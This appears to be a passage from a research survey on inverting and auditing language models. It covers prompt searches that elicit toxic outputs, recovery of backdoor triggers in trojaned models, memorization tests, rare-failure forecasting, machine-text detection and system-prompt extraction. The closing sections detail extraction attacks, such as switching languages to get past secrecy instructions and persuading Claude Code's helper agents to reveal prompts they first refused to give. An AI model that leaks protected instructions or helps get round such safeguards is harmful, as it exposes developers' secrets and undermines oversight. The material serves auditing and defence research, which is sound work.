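Skapars and colleagues believe that the first proposal to audit a language model this way came with ARCA, the search method of Jones and colleagues. ARCA can change the output as well as the prompt, so the auditor need not know the exact words of the bad output. The auditor describes the behaviour with a score φ(*x*, *y*), which might be high when the prompt *x* is in French and the output *y* is in English. ARCA then looks for the pair that maximizes

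φ(*x*, *y*) + *λ* log P(*y* | *x*)

The second term favours outputs that the model would produce after the prompt, and *λ* sets its weight. If P(*y* | *x*) is above one half, every token in the output also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding is certain to produce that output.

Searches that rely only on gradients have trouble changing the output, because the gradient at an output token shows how that token affects the probability of later tokens but not how likely the model was to write the token itself. ARCA accounts for that likelihood by running the model once to get the exact probability of every token at that position. In a search for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, ARCA found examples reliably and AutoPrompt found none.

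The researchers also tested ARCA on fixed outputs. They did not let the prompt share any token with the output, so the search could not succeed by having the model repeat part of the prompt. One test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022 as outputs. The models were a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. The table shows how often each search found a prompt that led to the chosen name.

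| Method | GPT-2, any tokens | GPT-2, lowercase only | GPT-J, any tokens | GPT-J, lowercase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |

The lowercase condition ruled out lists of capitalized words, which made up many of the nonsensical prompts.

Prompts that produce toxic comments were harder to find. For three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded, although there may be no prompt that produces some of these comments under greedy decoding. Among comments for which at least one search found a prompt, ARCA's average success rate on GPT-2 was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt.

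Some of the prompts exposed mistakes that ordinary users could run into. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and named Rick Scott as governor of Florida after he had left office. Other prompts were less natural, such as "estchef tenant", a jumble of French that led to "in the city". The researchers added a reward for fluency and set the opening words in advance to make the prompts more readable, then selected the examples they discuss.

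ARCA also found harmless-looking openings about celebrities that GPT-2 finished with insults. The toxicity score rated each word separately because the search had exploited errors in a full toxicity classifier. But scoring word by word can miss a prompt that contains half of an unpleasant phrase, such as one ending in "mercy" that GPT-2 continued with "killing".

Jones and colleagues took 100 of the prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, which wrote something toxic after 20 of them. An auditor without a model's weights could therefore search for prompts on a smaller open model and try them on the larger one, but would miss any failure that only the larger model has.

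### Investigator agents

ARCA has to start a new search for every output. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* instead trains a model, called an investigator, to write prompts for any output of a given kind. In the main experiments, both the investigator and the target are versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Training has three stages:

1. The investigator learns to predict prompts from the target's answers, as a trained inverter does. One experiment used a million passages of web text as prompts.
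2. The investigator writes several prompts for each chosen output. The researchers compute the log-probability of the output after each prompt, and train the investigator to prefer the better prompt in each pair. This technique is called direct preference optimization.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage several times, lowering the reward for prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would have written:

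   reward = log P(*y* | *x*) − *λ* log P_earlier(*x* | *y*)

The third stage exists because preference training tends to settle on one strategy. For the output "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the same words. Once the reward penalized repetition, a later investigator wrote "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our". This prompt gives an auditor much more information about what the model has learned.

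The full training objective rewards likelihood, fluency and variety. If all three had equal weight, the ideal investigator would sample prompts from the posterior in Bayes' rule. In the web text experiment, the researchers gave fluency only a tenth of the weight of likelihood, so training favored prompts that worked over prompts that people would type.

To test whether prompts could elicit specific strings, the researchers used 574 harmful sentences, such as threats, and allowed 25 attempts at each. Llama 3.1 8B produced 98.8% of them word for word. That was in the first round of preference training, where repetition was a common strategy, so some of the successes may show only that the model repeats what it is told. ARCA would have excluded those cases because it bans tokens shared between the prompt and the output. But the later rounds, which used other strategies, also succeeded on at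 least 95% of the sentences.

When tried on other models, the prompts worked for 75.8% of the sentences on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model of the same family, but for only 11.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 10% on GPT-4o.

### Behaviours described in words

An auditor is often looking for a kind of behaviour rather than a particular sentence. For these cases, the researchers trained a second model to write an answer that fits a description of the behaviour, and the investigator then searched for a prompt that would make the target model produce that answer. A language model judged whether the target's actual answer fitted the description.

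| Stage of training | False beliefs | Signs of mental disorder |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| After preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The false beliefs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and the signs of disorder came from a psychiatric manual. The table gives the share of descriptions for which at least one of 25 prompts worked. Most of the success was already present after supervised training, so the two later stages added less here than the training procedure might suggest.

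Some examples are better evidence of false beliefs than others. One target was the false belief that the colour red angers bulls. The investigator asked what "visual and auditory cues" matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model replied that the colour of the cape stimulates the bull's instinct to charge. The question doesn't mention red, so this is a real mistake that a curious user might encounter. Another target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person story about having been bitten, and the model played along. The judge counted this as a success, but continuing a story isn't necessarily a factual error. The 85.2% figure therefore probably overstates how often the investigator found false beliefs.

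### From single prompts to a catalogue

Several of the researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab that has since extended the method to rarer behaviours. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained why rare behaviours are hard to find. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a million, nearly every prompt the investigator tries earns no reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

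Transluce's solution is the propensity bound, which its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a description. A separate proposal model writes answers that show the behaviour, and the calculation uses the target's probability of writing them. A standard bound of this kind is

log P(behaviour | *x*) ≥ average of [log P(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y*)]

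where *q* is the proposal model and the average runs over the answers *y* that it writes. If *q* always writes the same answer, the bound is simply the log-probability of that answer. An investigator can then tell that a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of success is better than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even though neither would succeed in a few thousand trials. Transluce used the bound to train investigators that write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

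In July 2026, Transluce released *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue of what such methods find. It covers over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in leading open-weight models. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name, and others are dangerous. Transluce notes that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often come to light only after widespread use.

### Looking for planted triggers

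In all these audits, any prompt that brings out the behaviour is enough, but finding a backdoor requires the exact trigger. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether search can recover such triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organizers trained Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each after any of ten secret triggers. Contestants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers.

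The competition scored the guesses on recall and attack success. Recall measured how closely the most similar guess matched each planted trigger, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack success, also measured with BLEU, was how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given the guesses. The table shows results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Recall | Attack success |
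|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any of the target strings, but its guesses were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Its recall was 0.167, and random sentences score about as high because they happen to share a few words with the real triggers. The score therefore does not mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers.

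The two scores differ so much because the search optimizes for effectiveness, and the planted trigger is only one of many strings that work and often not the most effective. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily found better strings nearby. The organizers tried to fix this in the models for the final round, but the search could still often improve on the planted triggers.

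A high attack success score is also poor evidence that a model has a backdoor. GCG can force many outputs from models that nobody has tampered with, so a working string may be an accidental trigger. One team did find evidence of planting in the speed of the search. Searching for one target's trigger was much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. Only an auditor who already has some of the triggers can use this method.

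Real auditors would usually have less information than the contestants. They might not know the malicious outputs or have the original model for comparison. Maloyan and colleagues also cite work on backdoors that are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, though so far only for toy models.

More information about the output can narrow the gap. SODA made its six exact recoveries on a model built for this competition, but it used the logits, while contestants had only the target text. Another approach is to test the candidates. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage that uses reworded prompts and small alterations to separate planted triggers from other strings that produce the target output. They call this stage critical and their results promising.

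*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant in the challenge, again reports that most recovered triggers did not match the originals. It suggests that the gap between recovered and original triggers grows with model size, but does not test this. The idea is plausible because a larger model may respond to more strings, but it might also learn the planted trigger more precisely.

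### The compression test for memorized text

Inversion can also show whether a model has memorized a text, which matters in disputes over copyright and personal data. Finding a prompt that makes the model produce the text is not enough, because "repeat this sentence" works for any text. Schwarzschild and colleagues solve this by counting tokens. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = length of the text / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

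Under this definition, a text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A prompt that contains the whole text is at least as long as the text, so it can't give a ratio above 1.

In the "Iron imper" example, the quote has 16 words and three punctuation marks, or 19 tokens if each counts as one. The search found two tokens that produced it, a ratio of 19/2 = 9.5. But those two tokens followed the request "Give me a famous quote.", which has six tokens counted the same way and surely helped. With the request included, the ratio is 19/8, or about 2.4. The quote passes either way, but a less famous text might pass only if the request is left out.

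The main tests used Pythia models and no fixed request. By this measure, Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotes, and larger Pythia models had memorized more. Pythia-1.4B had also memorized some Wikipedia sentences, mostly ones that appear many times online. As a check, the researchers tried news sentences published after the models were trained. None had a ratio above 1, and neither did any of the 100 random strings in their earlier check.

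The news sentences are the more convincing check, because a hundred random strings would almost certainly all fail the test whatever the model had learned. With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, there are |*V*|^*m* strings of *m* tokens, but only about |*V*|^(*m*−1) prompts shorter than that. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one output, so at most about one string in |*V*| can have a prompt shorter than itself, or one in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

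The test is most useful for checking whether a model has really forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama 2 Chat in its system prompt not to give famous quotes. It refused ordinary requests, but the search found a short string that made it give one. They also taught a small model facts about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of those facts. After 16 steps of this training, the model could no longer give any of the targeted answers word for word when asked the questions, but a considerable share of those answers still had a ratio above 1.

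A low ratio is weaker evidence than a high one because GCG can miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio may be lower than the true one. A high ratio can also mislead when the text follows a simple rule. For example, "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long answer, but a model that can count doesn't need to have memorized the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with creative works.

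### From a working prompt to a probability

A short prompt that produces a text is enough to show that the model has memorized it. For most other behaviours, an auditor also wants to know how likely they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) object in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common ones if it gets stuck or covers the wrong kind of prompt.

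One reply is to account for how unusual the search's prompts are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do this with importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution *q* that makes the unwanted output more likely, then weight each success by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the prompt distribution they care about.

Suppose 100 prompts lead to the output and each has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under *p*. The probability of the output is then 10⁻⁶. If *q* gives each of these prompts a probability of 0.005, half of the sampled prompts will succeed. Each success has a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, the right answer. A few dozen samples give a good estimate, whereas random testing would need millions.

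Wu and Hilton built one of their samplers from GCG. It uses GCG's gradients to propose token changes and Metropolis–Hastings to accept or reject them. They point out that any search for bad prompts can be turned into an estimator this way, as long as the auditor can compute the weights.

Their second approach runs ordinary random prompts through the model and splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how often the result would produce the unwanted token. This can work even if none of the prompts produces the token itself. Combining the parts from 65,536 prompts gives over four billion artificial hidden states. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

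Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a given token would be the model's top choice after a random prompt. They measured the true probabilities with over four billion samples and found values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, and both beat random testing. But search would fail on a model that computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody could find a prompt that produced a chosen output, although the output's probability would be easy to estimate.

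Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling looks less dependable on the rarest outputs, where it often finds no prompt that works and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real auditor would not have those probabilities. Like RareTrap, the method Parulekar and Liu propose reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, but it works on hidden states. It was generally more accurate than Wu and Hilton's hidden-state method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method tends to overestimate, so it is safer for an auditor most worried about missing a danger.

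All these experiments used very small models, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic because a developer could filter them out.

### Forecasting from a small test

The 2025 forecasting study works with commercial models and whole answers. It gives each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single trial but has an elicitation probability of 0.001. If users send 500,000 prompts, each with even a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is over 99%.

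Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability *p* of the worst prompt among *n*. They expect −log(−log *p*) to rise linearly with log *n*, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The trend therefore points to a risk of failure at larger scales, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably show none.

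The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

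In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. A smaller test that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, which would not hold for attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

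## Can inversion show where a text came from, and what it was answering?

Companies and teachers might use inversion to settle arguments about where a text came from. How much they can prove by finding a prompt that would produce the text depends on the question they are trying to answer.

### Did this model write this text?

Skapars and colleagues imagine a complaint about a quiz model. A user reports that the model told their family "Your face is ugly" but doesn't say what they typed. The developer can't reproduce the insult and wants either to find the prompt that produced it or to show that no such prompt exists.

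The researchers tried two searches that don't use gradients. The genetic search keeps 1,000 candidate prompts and randomly replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps their tokens. The particle swarm search moves 500 points around an embedding space, pulls each towards the best positions found so far, and turns the points back into text. The table shows how often the best candidate was a weak inversion before and after 200 minutes of searching.

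| Starting point | Genetic: before | Genetic: after | Swarm: before | Swarm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 31% | 11% | 27% |
| Copy of the output | 86% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| Trained inverter's guesses | 72% | 83% | 73% | 73% |

Neither the genetic search nor the swarm search ever found an original prompt. The genetic search still found none after running for 40 hours on GPT-2 and Llama 2 Chat.

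A working prompt does not prove the accuser right, because it may contain a copy of the output. A plain copy was already a weak inversion 86% of the time. The genetic search then added text around the copy, which probably encouraged the model to repeat it. Such a prompt works as well for a forged insult as for a real one. The target models had probably not written the test outputs, which came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers required only that the target had some chance of producing them.

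Theory also gives reason for caution. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a standard transformer with almost any weights can produce any chosen output, given the right input vectors. They found vectors that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. The proof does not extend directly to typed prompts, because a user can choose only tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

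A failed search does not clear the developer either. Every output in the test had at least one working prompt, the original, but the genetic search found no working prompt for 69% of the outputs when it started from random tokens. Trying obvious prompts by hand can also mislead. GPT-2 was less likely to write "Your face is ugly" after a request for an insult than after "Your face is pretty." Skapars and colleagues report that SODA, with access to logits, finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. Its failure is therefore good evidence against a four-token prompt but not against a longer one.

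### A signature in the logprobs

A user who had saved the logprobs could prove more. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, showed that logprobs identify the model that computed them. Nearly all current models rescale their internal vector to a fixed length just before the final matrix *W*, so all possible vectors lie on a sphere. The remaining calculations stretch, rotate and shift this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse that differs for each model.

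Suppose the vector has two numbers and a length of 1, and the model triples the first number. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then becomes (1.8, 0.8). To check an output, a verifier divides the first number by 3 and measures the length. The output (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, so it fits the model. The output (1.8, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.5), which has a length of 0.78, so it must have come from somewhere else.

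In tests on four open models, outputs were closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other model's by several orders of magnitude. The verifier does not need the prompt. A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse, which requires about 8.4 million outputs for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate that computing the ellipse would take thousands of years with known methods.

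A forger could instead collect genuine logprobs from many harmless answers and splice them together so that the top tokens spell out an insult. An inverter can help detect this by estimating the first half of an answer from the second. If the actual first half is very different from the estimate, someone has probably tampered with the record.

The signature shows which model computed the probabilities but not what prompt it was given. A user who typed "repeat after me" followed by the insult would also get a genuine signature. The scheme requires the developer to share the ellipse with a trusted third party and to return logprobs, which many services don't provide.

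### Did a machine write this text?

*IPAD* uses inversion to detect machine-written text when nobody knows which model might have written it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *IPAD*, fine-tuned three versions of Phi-3, an open Microsoft model, for the following steps:

1. An inverter reads the text and guesses a prompt that could have produced it.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a new text from the guessed prompt.
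3. A second fine-tuned model compares the two texts and decides whether a machine wrote the original. In a simpler version, a third model skips the new text and judges whether the guessed prompt could have produced the original.

The comparison models were trained only on essays, half written by students and half by language models. On similar essays, the version that compares two texts correctly identified 99.7% of the students' essays and all of ChatGPT's.

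The next table shows how IPAD and a RoBERTa-based classifier, the best of the other detectors tested, did on unfamiliar and deliberately altered texts. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. Guessing scores 50%.

| Test texts | Rival | IPAD: prompt and text | IPAD: two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic abstracts | 81.1% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
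| News | 76.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Stories | 86.3% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Reviews | 87.8% | 98.5% | 89.3% |
| Attack: special prompts | 92.8% | 86.9% | 93.1% |
| Attack: paraphrasing | 90.0% | 82.7% | 95.9% |
| Attack: small changes | 92.1% | 95.0% | 95.3% |

The version that compares two texts averaged 95.7% on the four unfamiliar kinds of text and 94.8% on altered text. The simpler version did about as well on unfamiliar text but much worse on paraphrases.

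Even with such accuracy, a flag doesn't prove that a particular student used a language model. If a tenth of essays are machine-written and a detector is right about 95% of essays of either kind, about a third of the essays it flags will be the students' own work.

IPAD's designers hope that showing users the guessed prompt and the new text will help them judge for themselves. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) objects that an inverter will also offer a prompt for a human-written text, which may lead users to believe that a machine wrote it. The paper did not test this, but IPAD's own results support it. A student's essay usually does have a prompt, the essay question. For student essays, the inverter's guesses had an embedding similarity of 0.57 to the real questions, not far below the 0.69 for machine-written ones.

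The evidence can also be hard to interpret without training. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make IPAD's two comparisons, it recognized only 33% of the human essays with one wording and 12.5% with the other. In their user study, nine of ten people rated their trust in IPAD at 4 or 5 out of 5. But each person saw only one human-written article and one machine-written article, and the ratings don't measure whether the guessed prompts led anyone to the right verdict.

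Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, marks passages and explains why each one looks human or machine-written. It reached an AUROC of 92.7% on 5,000 texts. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, it caught 64% of the machine-written ones. Creo and Ranganath did not compare TELL with IPAD, so the two detectors' figures don't show which is better. They also report that Fast-DetectGPT scored 99% in its original paper but 84%, 55% and 46% in later studies, which is a reason to distrust detectors' first results.

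### Undoing a paraphrase

Rewording a machine-written text often gets it past a detector. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) try to recover the original wording before running the detector. They trained Mistral 7B to do this using pairs of paraphrases and originals. A separate classifier picks out texts that look like machine paraphrases. For each one, the trained model generates 100 possible originals, and the detector runs on the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase.

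The test combined human texts, paraphrases of human texts and paraphrases of machine-written texts. The detector had to classify paraphrases of human texts as human. Across seven detectors and three kinds of text, inversion raised the average AUROC from 70% to 82%. Rivera Soto and colleagues describe this as a 22% improvement, which matches the average relative gain, not the gain in percentage points.

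The recovered texts are not reliable copies of the originals. When the original was machine-written, the paraphrase had a BLEU score of 17 against it, and a single recovery attempt raised that to 34. When a person wrote the original, the score rose only from 8 to 13, probably because human wording is harder for a language model to predict. A teacher could use the method to improve a detector's score, but could not present the recovered text as the student's text before paraphrasing.

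### Is someone else using this system prompt?

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its system prompt already has the prompt, so it has nothing to reconstruct. It can compare the two chatbots' answers instead. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, propose this test:

1. The owner asks its own chatbot 25 questions, three times each, and averages the embeddings of the three answers to each question.
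2. It does the same with the suspect chatbot, and with its own model running an unrelated prompt from the same field.
3. For each question, it calculates a gap:

   gap = similarity(own, suspect) − similarity(own, unrelated)

4. If more than half of the gaps are positive, it concludes that the suspect is using a copy.

Subtracting the second similarity is necessary because two answers to the same question resemble each other whatever the system prompt is. In one test with general knowledge questions, answers from a paraphrased copy had an average similarity of 0.937 to the originals, but subtracting the second similarity left a gap of only 0.091.

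The researchers collected 288,000 answers from four model families on eight kinds of task. AUROC averaged 87.6% when both chatbots used the same model and 72.5% when they used different ones. In one test, AUROC rose from 87.8% to 98.0% when the researchers chose questions on which the company's own prompt and the unrelated prompt lead to very different answers.

Rewriting the stolen prompt did little to hide it. After a complete rewrite, AUROC was still at least 88.9% on six tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone lowered AUROC from 97.8% to 54.7% on a task with short answers, though the same sentence had almost no effect on general knowledge questions.

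Chen and colleagues calculate that 25 questions detect a copy more than 99.9% of the time, but this figure leaves out false accusations. They expect an innocent suspect's average gap to be about zero. If about half of its gaps are positive, the majority rule would flag about half of all innocent suspects as copies. If the questions are independent, requiring 19 positive gaps out of 25 would reduce this to under 1%, but it would catch only about 72% of copies at the 78.6% success rate per question that the researchers measured.

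A competitor who independently wrote a prompt for the same job would be even harder to clear of copying. The unrelated prompts in the tests always had a different task, such as checking drug interactions instead of making a diagnosis. A method that can still match a prompt after a complete rewrite may well flag independent work as a copy.

A hidden mark in the prompt could help with this problem, because an independently written prompt would not contain it. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few tokens to the system prompt that make the model repeat a chosen signal when the owner sends a special query. A gradient-based search chooses the tokens, the query and the signal together. The method also alters a few important tokens in the original prompt so that the prompt works badly if a thief removes the additions. The outputs matched the signal with an average similarity of 99.3%,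 and the mark lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

The owner can check for this mark using only the suspect's text, but has to add it before the theft and needs the model's weights to design it. Yang and colleagues also assume that the thief will use a similar model and change the prompt very little, since heavily optimized prompts often work poorly on other models.

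### Which question did the model answer?

Inversion can also be useful when everyone knows the prompt. A model may answer a slightly different question from the one a user asked, for example by inventing a detail that the question left out. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, use this idea to decide when a model should decline to answer. Their method, Trace Inversion, works on the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer:

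1. The model writes a reasoning trace for the user's question.
2. The model then sees only the trace and reconstructs the question that it seems to answer.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the real one. One measures embedding similarity, another asks the language model to compare intent and context, and the third uses Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects unsupported statements.
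4. If at least two checks find a mismatch, the model declines to answer.

In one example, the user describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a ride on a phone and asks who "was not comfortable" using it. The description doesn't include the answer. Trace Inversion used the model's reasoning to reconstruct a question about who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on age. The embedding check missed this small change, but Granite Guardian caught it.

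The researchers compared Trace Inversion with five other methods on nine sets of questions and four models. They counted a decision as correct if the model declined a question it would have got wrong or answered one it would have got right.

| Model | Best other method overall | Trace Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.4% | 73.3% |
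| gpt-oss-120b | 64.8% | 76.2% |

Trace Inversion scored highest in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. It led the best competing method in each combination by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Its accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower on sets that included unanswerable questions than on other sets in the same subject area, while the other methods' accuracy fell by an average of 13 to 20 points.

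Roughly a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. The comparison also leaves out the simplest policy, never declining to answer. That policy's score would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, which could be high on easy questions.

The results are also only indirect evidence for the theory that models fail because they answer the wrong question. A model that understands a question can still make an arithmetic mistake, and its trace would then lead back to the right question. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research showing that traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the model misread the question.

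### Logs and watermarks

A complete provider log would settle the quiz model dispute better than any search, because it would contain both the prompt and the answer. Providers could also find the source of a paraphrase by searching their logs for texts with a similar meaning. But a log covers only one provider's models, storing every output might be too expensive, and a user may not trust a log kept by the company they are accusing. A watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider adds to the choice of words, lets someone check a text without a log, but it usually needs a fairly long passage, and paraphrasing weakens it. It also identifies only the model, so it would not show whether the user's prompt had asked for the insult. Finlayson and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output, but computing such proofs makes running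 the model much more expensive. None of these methods can show whether a model misunderstood a question, so Trace Inversion has to work from the model's reasoning.

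## How exposed are system prompts and private user text?

Prompt recovery can harm both the companies that build on language models and the people who use them. Many companies run their product on a model that anyone can rent, so the system prompt is much of what sets the product apart. A competitor who obtains it can build a close copy. Some developers also put passwords or access keys in the system prompt. Users could have their private text exposed, such as a medical question or a draft contract.

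An attacker who wants a system prompt can ask the model to repeat it. This can work because the system prompt is part of every conversation, including the attacker's. Another user's message normally isn't in the attacker's conversation, so the model can't repeat it on request. To recover that message, an attacker needs either the answer that the user received or a signal leaked from the computers running the model.

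### Asking for the system prompt

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often models reveal their prompts when asked. They gave 11 models prompts from three collections, tried up to 105 differently worded requests to repeat each prompt, and picked the reply that agreed best with the others. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success ranged from 68% for Alpaca 7B to 95% for the largest Llama 2 Chat model, and was 86% for GPT-4. When the reply had to contain every sentence of the prompt word for word, the averages were between 43% and 74%. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

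None of these models had instructions to keep the prompt secret, but commercial chatbots often do. Microsoft's Bing Chat was told not to discuss its instructions. Asking for them in English failed, but the same request in Japanese produced what seemed to be the whole prompt, probably because a filter checked only for the English text. The researchers could check their extraction from one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic's Amanda Askell had posted a version of its system prompt. The extracted text lacked three sentences of the posted version and had one extra. The same differences appeared in several languages, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

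Developers have since trained models to rank the system prompt above the user's requests, but a persistent attacker can still extract secrets from most models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models available through OpenRouter. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, including translation. An AI agent guided by a researcher got the code out of 296 models, or 82%. More than half of the successful attempts switched from English to another language, most often French. The other 67 models may be no safer, because the researchers discarded 17 and had not finished testing the remaining 50.

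The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once, so it doesn't show how often a typical request succeeds. A 16-character code is also much less text to extract than a full system prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that a standard attack did worse as system prompts became longer and more structured, and when the service edited the model's output before showing it. The high success rates from 2023, which came from fairly short prompts, may therefore overstate how often attacks succeed on current products.

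Models can still reveal long prompts, however. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its helper agents, which had their own prompts, refused at first but revealed them when Claude Code asked more persuasively. The researchers could compare one helper's prompt with a copy someone had taken from the program's code. The wording differed, but the embedding similarity was 0.94.

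Zheng and colleagues also report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, within 20 attempts each. This result is much weaker, because they didn't have the true prompts. They counted an extraction as successful if a model's accounts of its instructions had an average embedding similarity of at least 0.7. A model can produce consistent accounts of an invented prompt, especially if they all include instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Eleven of the 41 models (about 27%) named the wrong company as their developer, which a real system prompt is unlikely to do. Some of the models may also have had no hidden prompt to reveal, because programmers who connect to a model directly usually supply their own system prompt.

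Other evidence comes from products in everyday use. Serpa and colleagues list several cases, including a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable. Some of these attacks exposed secret prompts, and ten vendors confirmed the flaws. In 2025, Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92% of 14,904 customized versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction. Public collections on GitHub hold what appear to be the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit. Researchers use these collections as test data.

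### What inversion adds

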